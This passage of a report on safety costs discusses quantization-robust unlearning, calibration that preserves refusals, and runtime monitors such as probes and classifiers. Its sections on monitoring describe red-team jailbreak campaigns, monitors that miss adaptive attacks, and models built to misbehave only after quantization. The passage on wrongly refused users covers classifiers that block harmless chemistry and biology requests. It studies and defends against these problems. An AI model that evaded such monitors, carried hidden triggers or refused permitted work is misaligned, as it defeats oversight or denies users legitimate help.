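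Unlearning usually makes small changes to the model to protect its other abilities. Three common benchmarks use learning rates of at most 10⁻⁵, compared with a peak of 3 × 10⁻⁴ in the training of Llama 3 8B. Zhang and colleagues therefore tried larger changes, but only to the parts of the model most relevant to the unwanted text. For the method in the table, this cut the 4-bit score from 75.6 to 16.4, but the score for related material the model was supposed to remember also fell, from 51.3 to 35.5.

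Later fixes use much the same idea. *Quantization-Robust LLM Unlearning via Low-Rank Adaptation* (2026) describes using LoRA to concentrate the update into fewer, larger changes. In *Quantization-Robust Unlearning through the Lens of Retain-Forget Loss Landscapes Interaction*, Wang, Deng and colleagues (2026) updated only the layers most important for forgetting. *Forgetting Only What Matters* (2026) also selects particular layers. These methods need little or no extra compute in the final run, but finding good settings is harder. Zhang and colleagues searched over 45 combinations of three learning rates, five weights for preserving other knowledge and three thresholds for choosing parts of the model.

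Quantization may undo unlearning less for dangerous knowledge than for copyrighted text. *Large Language Model Unlearning Under the Microscope* (2025) reports that unlearning particular texts was much less stable under quantization than unlearning the weapons-related knowledge that WMDP tests. Both the benchmark and the unlearning method affected the result, so a developer still needs to test the quantized model.

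### Safety measures during calibration

The calibration step gives developers a chance to preserve refusals, and it may not even require harmful prompts. Wee, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Safety-Preserving PTQ via Contrastive Alignment Loss*, used 128 samples of ordinary Wikipedia text. Their method compares the quantized model's predictions with those of the safety-trained model and of the base model it came from:

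$$\text{loss} = D(\text{safety-trained},\ \text{quantized}) - 0.75 \times D(\text{base},\ \text{quantized})$$

*D* measures how far apart two sets of predictions are. The first term keeps the quantized model close to the safety-trained one. The second pushes it away from the base model, but only on the 500 possible next tokens where the two full-precision models differ most. Together, the terms are meant to protect whatever fine-tuning added, including safety.

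With the new method, the whole process took 26 minutes for Llama 2 7B on one A100 chip, compared with 22 minutes for the standard method it builds on. The extra four minutes would cost about 13 cents at $2 per GPU hour. On Llama 3.1 8B, with both weights and activations at 4 bits, the new method scored 60.1 on a safety benchmark, compared with 57.5 for the standard method and 62.6 at full precision. It therefore recovered about half of the loss. The benchmark mostly measures whether a model recognises unsafe choices rather than whether it refuses harmful requests. The gain on Qwen2 7B was only 0.3 points.

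In *Q-realign*, Tan, Song and colleagues (2026) added harmful prompts to the calibration data to repair models that fine-tuning had made less likely to refuse. They first trained a simple probe for each layer of the original model to tell harmful prompts from harmless ones. They then chose quantization settings that kept activations on harmless prompts close to their previous values and moved activations on harmful prompts further toward the side the probe associates with harm. The quantized model could then recognise harmful prompts more clearly and refuse them.

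After fine-tuning on data with 10% harmful examples, Llama 2 7B gave harmful answers to 44.2% of harmful requests. The 8-bit version made with this method gave harmful answers to 8.7%, and its accuracy on a general knowledge test fell by only half a point. In a similar test on Gemma 2 9B, accuracy fell by 2.3 points. The method took 1.4 GPU hours for the 7-billion-parameter model and needed 7 GB of memory, because it processes one layer at a time. All 1.4 hours are extra for a developer who would otherwise have used plain rounding, but only part of that time is extra for one who would have used an optimised calibration method.

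### Keeping some weights at higher precision

Another option is to keep the weights that matter most for safety at 16 bits. Al Hakim, Wicaksono and Koto (2026), in *Preserving Fairness and Safety in Quantized LLMs Through Critical Weight Protection*, rank each weight by how strongly it affects performance on safety examples, minus a multiple of how strongly it affects performance on ordinary text. They add a similar score for fairness, then leave the highest-ranked weights unquantized. Finding these weights takes some computation but no retraining.

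The main drawback is memory use. If a fraction *k* of the weights stays at 16 bits and the rest goes to 4, the average is 4 + 12*k* bits per weight, or 5.2 bits if 10% stay at 16. Chen and colleagues tested a version of this approach and, by default, treat the top 60% of weights as safety-critical. Keeping that many at 16 bits would raise the average to 11.2 bits, so a model with 7 billion parameters would need 9.8 GB instead of the 3.5 GB it needs with every weight at 4 bits. An ordinary 8-bit version needs only 7 GB and often loses little safety, so it may be the better choice.

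The model also uses the extra memory every time it runs, so the approach makes more sense when it protects few weights. In Beam, for example, rounding the feedforward layers that every token uses would have saved only 0.5% of the memory of the 4-bit version. Reflection AI left those layers at 16 bits to preserve general accuracy, not specifically for safety.

### Repairing the model afterwards

*Q-resafe* repairs a model that has already been quantized. Both the original and the quantized model answer the same prompts, and preference tuning trains the quantized model to favour the original's answers over its own. This requires no human labels. The method updates only the weights most important for safety and rounds the changes to the same low precision, so the repaired model takes no more memory to serve.

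In Llama 2 7B, the repair took 1.2 GPU hours, cost about $2.40, and reduced attack success from 42.2% to 1.8%. Updating all the weights took 2.1 hours and reduced attack success to 1.6%. The starting rate matches the QLoRA model's, so the repair probably reversed more damage from fine-tuning than from rounding. Repairing the model after quantization also avoids the risk that rounding will erase the repair, as it can erase unlearning.

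| Measure | Extra compute | Memory | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety term with ordinary calibration text (Wee and colleagues) | About 4 minutes on one chip | Unchanged in use | Safety score 60.1, up from 57.5 |
| Harmful prompts in calibration (Tan and colleagues) | Up to 1.4 GPU hours | 7 GB to run the method | Harmful answers down from 44.2% to 8.7% |
| Safety-critical weights at 16 bits (Chen and colleagues) | Scoring the weights | About 11 bits per weight if 60% are kept | Attack success 25.0%, compared with 42.4% for ordinary 4-bit AWQ |
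| Preference tuning after quantization (Chen and colleagues) | 1.2 GPU hours | Unchanged in use | Attack success down from 42.2% to 1.8% |

The results come from different tests and starting points, so they can't be used to rank the measures. The teams worked with models of at most 13 billion parameters, and larger models would need more compute. But even if the most compute-intensive repair took a thousand times as much, it would still use little compared with pretraining a leading model.

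### Testing the version that users get

The proposal that requires the least extra compute is to run the planned safety tests on the version that people will use. A developer that serves only a 4-bit model can test that model instead of the 16-bit original, with no added compute. The same applies when a developer trains a model with rounding in place and releases only the low-precision version.

Testing an additional version is also cheap. If Beam answers 2,000 requests with 1,000 tokens each, the answers take about 9 × 10¹⁶ FLOPs. Even if the chips are fifty times less efficient at generating answers than DeepSeek's were at pretraining, the test takes about four GPU hours, compared with 48 for Beam's 4-bit calibration. A reasoning model that generates 10,000 tokens per answer would need about 40 GPU hours, or $80 at $2 an hour, plus the cost of judging the answers.

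The test has to use many prompts because quantization changes many individual answers. At 8 bits, Kaya's judge gave a different verdict on 3–10% of prompts, even though the overall rate of harmful answers barely moved. At 4 bits, the verdict changed on about 18% of prompts for two of the models. With 18% of verdicts changing, a comparison on 562 prompts has a margin of error of about 3.5 points either way. With 100 prompts, the margin is about 8 points, which could easily hide a serious loss of safety.

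Kadadekar suggests a screen for deciding which quantized versions of a model need a full safety test first. It measures how much the opening words and length of the model's refusals have changed. The screen flagged all ten versions in which refusals had fallen sharply while quality held up, and rated 23 of the 45 quantized versions as low risk. The model must still generate answers, so the screen mainly saves the work of judging them. Kadadekar cautions that it needs recalibrating for other models and software.

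Al Hakim and colleagues found that safety declined more in Korean and Arabic than in English, so an English test could miss much of the damage. Tests also need to include harmless requests to catch cases like Llama-3.2-3B, which became harder to jailbreak partly because it refused more requests that resembled jailbreaks, including harmless ones. People can deliberately build models that misbehave only after quantization, so anyone who quantizes a model from an untrusted source has another reason to test the result.

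A developer can't test every copy of a model that it releases for download, because users often make their own 4-bit versions with a single command. But it can publish a tested low-precision version so that fewer people need to make one. If the developer used unlearning, it should also test whether the removed knowledge has returned in that version.

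## What monitoring costs in deployed systems

A developer that keeps a model on its own servers can check requests and answers as they pass through and stop the harmful ones. Each check takes some compute, but a probe takes very little because it reads activations that the model computes anyway.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) estimates the compute needed to monitor a model with a linear probe and with a separate monitor model. A linear probe multiplies each activation by a fixed weight and adds up the results. The paper's estimate for an open model with 27 billion parameters uses 46 layers with 4,096 activations each, so the probe needs 2 × 46 × 4,096, or about 377,000 FLOPs per token. A separate monitor with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion FLOPs per token. The served model uses 54 billion, so the separate monitor adds 15% to serving compute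 and the probe adds 0.0007%.

However, a separate model is usually more accurate than a simple probe. Since 2025, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have looked for ways to get most of that accuracy with a small fraction of the compute.

### A separate model as a filter

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) describes the first version of Anthropic's classifiers. One fine-tuned language model reads the user's prompt, and another reads the answer as the main model writes it and can stop it at any token. Both are trained on sample conversations that another model generates from a "constitution", a written list of permitted and forbidden subjects. When the forbidden subjects change, the developer can edit the list and generate new examples.

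In the main test, classifiers built from Claude 3.5 Haiku guarded a larger model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, against requests about chemical weapons. They raised the share of jailbreak attempts blocked from 14% to 95%. They also raised the cost of serving by 23.7% and the refusal rate on ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points, or 19 more refusals in a sample of 5,000 conversations.

The best-known evidence of robustness comes from a different version, a prototype that people attacked for an estimated 3,000 hours or more without finding a universal jailbreak (an attack strategy that works on most questions in a subject). But the prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, so nobody could have sold it as a product. The practical version had only automated tests. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) describes a later public challenge in which 339 people got past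 the classifiers on the first of eight questions. Four of them answered all eight, taking about 50 hours on average.

The 23.7% figure is based on prices, not FLOPs. Sharma and colleagues applied Anthropic's list prices to an average conversation on its chat service, which had 19,323 input tokens and 607 output tokens. At the time, Sonnet, the main model, cost $3 per million tokens read and $15 per million written, and Haiku, used for the classifiers, cost $0.80 per million read. The conversation therefore cost about 6.7 cents for the main model and 1.6 cents for the classifiers, or about 24% as much.

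The added cost depends heavily on the ratio of input to output tokens. If users sent 1,000 tokens and received 1,000, the same classifiers would add only about 9%, because an output token costs five times as much as an input token and the classifiers produce very few output tokens. This kind of monitor therefore adds proportionally more to the cost of a service that processes long documents than to the cost of one that generates long answers.

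### Retraining one layer of the served model

Later in 2025, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues tested two ways to reuse the served model's computation for monitoring (*Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*). They trained each monitor on about 70,000 synthetic prompts, half of them requests for information about biological weapons, and compared the monitors with separate classifiers of several sizes.

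One method copies the model's final layer and retrains the copy to label prompts as harmful or harmless. The copy takes its input from the earlier layers, which have already processed the prompt, so the developer runs one extra layer instead of a second model. The original final layer is unchanged, so the model's answers stay the same.

The other method is a probe. The simplest kind averages the activations over the whole prompt, which can drown out one harmful passage in a long document. A better kind gives each token a score *s* and keeps a running average *E*:

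$$E_t = 0.5\,s_t + 0.5\,E_{t-1}$$

The highest value that *E* reaches becomes the score for the prompt, so a short harmful passage still counts.

| Monitor | Added compute, share of the served model | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Separate model, large | 25% | Reference |
| One retrained layer | 4.25% (illustrative) | About the same as the large separate model |
| Probe with running average | 0.1% (illustrative) | Between separate models costing 2% and 9% |
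| Probe with simple average | 0.1% (illustrative) | Below a separate model costing 0.6% |

Two of the overhead figures are illustrative because Anthropic keeps the design of its models confidential. Most of the 4.25% probably comes from the short question that the method adds to the end of each prompt rather than from the retrained layer, since a probe that used such a question had an estimated overhead of 3% by itself. Retraining up to 16 layers did not clearly improve on retraining one.

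The study's main weakness is that nobody attacked these monitors directly. The test included prompts from people who were trying to get past other classifiers on other models. An attacker who could make repeated attempts might find a probe easier to defeat than a separate model with the same score.

### How the cost fell in 2026

Constitutional Classifiers++ combines several of these ideas. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues paid people to attack the system at each stage of its development. They first replaced the two separate checks with one classifier that reads the answer together with the question, since some answers look harmless without the question. This classifier was more robust but used 50% more compute, because a larger model had to read the answers.

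They then put a smaller classifier in front of the large one. It checked every exchange and passed only the suspicious ones to the large classifier. Many false alarms were acceptable at this first stage, because flagging an exchange didn't refuse it. In the final version, a probe replaced the small classifier.

In the table, an attack counts as a high-risk vulnerability if it got useful answers to more than five of eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

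| System | Compute, first row = 100 | High-risk vulnerabilities | Attack attempts | Ordinary traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate checks of prompt and answer | 100 | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
| One classifier for the whole exchange | 150 | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then a large one | 27.8 | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and classifier together | 3.5 | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

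The expected cost of a two-stage system is

$$\text{cost} = c_1 + f c_2$$

where $c_1$ is the cost of running the first stage on everything, $c_2$ is what the second stage would cost if it also read everything, and *f* is the share of traffic passed on.

In the third system, the small classifier used about a third as much compute as the large one and passed on about 10% of traffic, so the total was $c_2/3 + 0.10c_2$, or $0.433c_2$. The total in the table is 27.8, so $c_2$ must be about 64. In the final system, the probe uses almost no compute and passed on about 5.5% of traffic, so the total should be 0.055 × 64, or 3.5, which matches the published figure.

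About 21 of the 24 units saved between the last two systems came from replacing the small classifier with a probe, and the other 3 came from passing on less traffic. Nearly all the remaining cost is for the second stage, so the total is roughly proportional to *f*. If a developer set the probe to pass on twice as much traffic, the cost would nearly double.

A probe needs careful training to do this job. Anthropic's probe uses every layer of the model and smooths its scores over 16 tokens, so that a single odd word doesn't set it off. Training also gives more weight to the tokens that the probe scores as most likely to be harmful, because a conversation that becomes harmful often starts with harmless text. On about 7,000 recorded attack exchanges, the probe was nearly as accurate as the large classifier. Their errors differed, and averaging their scores worked better than using either alone.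 The final system gives the probe 55% of the weight and the classifier 45%.

The security results are encouraging but rest on very few successful attacks. At the first system's rate, 198,000 attempts would have produced about four high-risk vulnerabilities, so finding only one could partly be luck. Nobody found a universal jailbreak for the final system in about 1,700 hours of attacks. Experts working outside the bounty program found universal jailbreaks for the third system, but they needed a lot of effort and automated tools.

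Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* describes an 87% drop in the refusal rate, from 0.38% to 0.05%. Better training and different alarm thresholds are more likely causes than the probe, because the first system in the table, a newer version of the 2025 design, already refused only 0.073%, and the last step raised refusals slightly.

### Forty times cheaper, 1% and 5%

The paper's headline figure is a 40-fold saving for the final system over the single classifier that cost 150. The saving is about 29-fold over the separate checks and 8-fold over the two-classifier cascade. None of these ratios gives the monitor's share of serving cost.

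That figure comes from Anthropic's summary, which gives the added compute as roughly 1% "if applied to Claude Opus 4.0 traffic". It is consistent with the earlier numbers. If the separate checks still added 23.7%, as they did in 2025, 3.5% of that would be about 0.8%.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave a higher figure the same month in his essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, which Fortune (2026) covered. He wrote that the classifiers for biological weapons are "close to 5% of total inference costs" in some models.

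Both can be true, because a monitor of fixed size adds a larger percentage to the cost of a cheaper model. Opus 4's list price was five times Sonnet 4.5's. If prices follow costs and the traffic is similar, a monitor that adds 1% to the cost of Opus 4 would add about 5% to the cost of Sonnet 4.5. Some models may also have been running an older system in January 2026, since Anthropic had only just finished a month-long trial of the new one on Sonnet 4.5, in which the monitor recorded what it would have refused. By the table's ratios, the two-classifier cascade would add 7–8% where the new system adds 1%. Amodei doesn't explain the figure, so either reason could be right.

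If half of Anthropic's $9.9 billion compute bill for the third quarter of 2026 went on serving, even 1% of serving costs would be about $50 million a quarter, or $200 million a year. That is more than the $160 million estimated earlier for a training run of 10²⁶ FLOPs. 5% would be about $1 billion a year. Amodei points out that no rule requires companies to keep such classifiers and worries that competitors could cut their costs by removing them.

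Safety reasoning took as much as 16% of total compute in some OpenAI launches, according to the company's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025). OpenAI uses small classifiers to pick out relevant content, then has a reasoning model compare it with a written policy. It accepts a higher cost per use because staff can change the policy without collecting new examples or retraining a classifier. It often starts a launch with strict rules and a lot of compute, then adjusts both as it learns about the risks.

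The two companies also monitor different subjects. OpenAI's system covers self-harm and generated images as well as biology, while Anthropic's 1% figure is for weapons alone. Probes for more subjects would add almost no compute themselves, but each would send more traffic to the second stage. If a developer covered five subjects and each probe passed on a different 5.5% of traffic, the second stage would process 27.5% of all traffic and the 1% would become 5%.

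### Google's probes and unfamiliar inputs

In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) tested probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks. These requests are hard to detect because they resemble ordinary security work. The team trained most of the probes on short prompts and conversations, then tested them on other kinds of input, including prompts of up to about a million tokens.

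| Monitor | Short harmless requests flagged | Long harmless prompts flagged | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Machine-written attacks missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe, simple average | 1.1% | 0.5% | 13.7% | 99.1% | 47.6% |
| Probe, running average | 1.0% | 13.6% | 11.4% | 1.7% | 14.2% |
| Probe with learned weights | 0.3% | 0.0% | 10.0% | 87.9% | 43.4% |
| The same, also trained on long prompts | 0.6% | 1.2% | 9.4% | 1.3% | 35.5% |
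| Probe that uses the worst short passage | 0.7% | 1.2% | 8.6% | 3.0% | 42.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash as a judge | 0.3% | 0.7% | 8.6% | 6.1% | 20.7% |

Two probes that worked well on short attacks missed nearly all the long ones. The running average fixed this, but it flagged more than a tenth of long harmless prompts and three-quarters of harmless conversations about security. Training on long prompts also worked, but it multiplied the training cost by 22 because the activations no longer fitted in the chips' memory. The team's preferred probe scores every stretch of ten tokens and uses the highest score. It caught 97% of long attacks without any long training examples.

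Overall, that probe was nearly as accurate as Gemini 2.5 Flash, a full language model, at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. Its weighted error was 2.6%, compared with 2.0% for Flash, on a scale that counts false alarms on ordinary requests ten times as heavily as missed attacks. A cascade, in which the probe passes some cases to Flash, beat Flash alone at about a fiftieth of the cost, and the most accurate setting sent Flash about 8% of cases, although the margins of error were wide.

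A probe needs a second stage because of its false alarms. Suppose ten requests in a million are real attacks. A probe that flags 0.7% of harmless requests and misses 8.6% of attacks would catch about nine attacks and raise about 7,000 false alarms. Refusing 7,000 harmless requests to stop nine attacks would be hard to justify, but having a better model check the flagged requests is cheap because they make up only about 0.7% of traffic.

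The last column of the table shows that the chosen probe missed 42.5% of attacks that another model had written specially for the test, and Flash missed 20.7%. Kramár and colleagues say that their methods don't significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapt to the monitor. Google has used the findings to deploy probes in Gemini, but the study covers only what users send, not what the model answers.

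### Users who are wrongly refused

A refusal rate of 0.05% is one request in 2,000, and real attacks are so rare that nearly all of those requests are probably harmless. Most users will hardly notice, but the refusals aren't spread evenly. Sharma and colleagues found a more noticeable increase for chemistry questions, and Anthropic's later probe flagged more harmless scientific requests than the separate classifiers did. A chemist could be refused much more often than the average user.

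Safeguards may trigger more often in some deployed systems, such as Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026. *It blocked us at 'hello' Anthropic Fable 5 refusing innocuous prompts* (Claburn, 2026) reports that Anthropic said Fable 5's safeguards would trigger in under 5% of sessions. This is a share of sessions, so it can't be compared directly with 0.05% of requests. If a session had 20 requests, a rate of 0.05% per request would affect about 1% of sessions, so Fable 5's safeguards may have triggered up to five times as often.

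Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* explains that the company knowingly accepted many false alarms in biology so it could release the model to everyone else. The system sends blocked requests to a less capable model, which is less disruptive than a flat refusal. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic reduced the biology blocks by about 85% in August but kept those on work such as virology and toxicology. Even after that change, Anthropic advised against using the model for professional biology research or drug development.

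Lost business of this kind belongs under *L* in the cost formula, and it can easily exceed the cost of compute. If serving takes 50 cents of each dollar of revenue, a monitor that raises serving costs by 1% costs half a cent per dollar. Losing 1% of revenue because biologists go elsewhere costs one cent per dollar, before subtracting the serving costs that the company saves. A second stage that takes more compute but refuses fewer people may therefore be cheaper.

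A developer can also exempt some customers from its classifiers. Anthropic's safeguards report describes manually vetting organizations that need answers the classifiers would block. Exempting them recovers some of the usefulness lost to blocking, but the vetting takes staff time, and Anthropic also pays outside firms to watch for exempted customers' stolen access keys.

### Upkeep

A probe is trained on one model's activations, so the developer has to train it again for each new model. Fine-tuning and quantization also change activations, so the developer has to test the probe again after either. A separate classifier reads text, so the developer can use it with a new model without retraining it, though it may be less accurate if the new model writes differently.

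Retraining a probe takes little compute. If the training set has 70,000 conversations of 5,000 tokens each, running them through a model with 100 billion active parameters takes about 7 × 10¹⁹ FLOPs. At the efficiency of DeepSeek's pretraining, that is about 58 GPU hours, or under $120 at $2 an hour. Training the probe itself adds very little. Kramár and colleagues trained each design from 100 random starting points and kept the best, but found that choosing a better design helped much more than choosing the best starting point.

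Testing whether the new monitor works is far more expensive. In its recent tests, Anthropic offered up to $35,000 for a single successful attack, and testers spent about 1,700 hours attacking the final system. Between releases, the company runs a bug bounty, pays vendors to look for jailbreaks in public forums and on black markets, and runs more powerful classifiers offline to find attacks that the live system missed. Anthropic estimates in its safeguards report that it can often fix a weakness in one to ten days, but that a fundamental one could take weeks or months. The 1% figure excludes staff time and probably the offline classifiers.

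Ordinary software bugs add to the work of monitoring. During the first bounty program, a bug let users receive up to 128 more tokens after the classifier had flagged an answer, which made one attack look at first like a universal jailbreak. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues recommend testing the complete system, since an accurate classifier is useless if the software around it doesn't stop the answer.

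### Privacy and access to the weights

A live probe needs to store very little about a conversation. Anthropic's probe keeps one running score from token to token, and the developer can discard the activations as usual. But to investigate an alarm, search for missed attacks or measure false alarms on real traffic, the developer has to keep some conversations, at least for a while, and let software or staff read them.

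Developers can limit this. For the harmless examples in its first training set, Anthropic used text from contractors instead of customers' conversations, although it measured refusals on a sample of real conversations. Google trained its probes partly on user traffic after removing personal data. But the main weakness of probes is unfamiliar inputs, and real traffic is the best source of such inputs. A company that promises customers not to keep their conversations can still run a probe, but will find it harder to discover the probe's mistakes.

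Monitoring can't protect a model that people download, because anyone who has the weights can run it without the monitor. Monitoring therefore protects a private model only while its weights stay secret. Anthropic's safeguards report lists weight theft among the ways around the company's classifiers, and the company has to pay separately for the security that prevents it.
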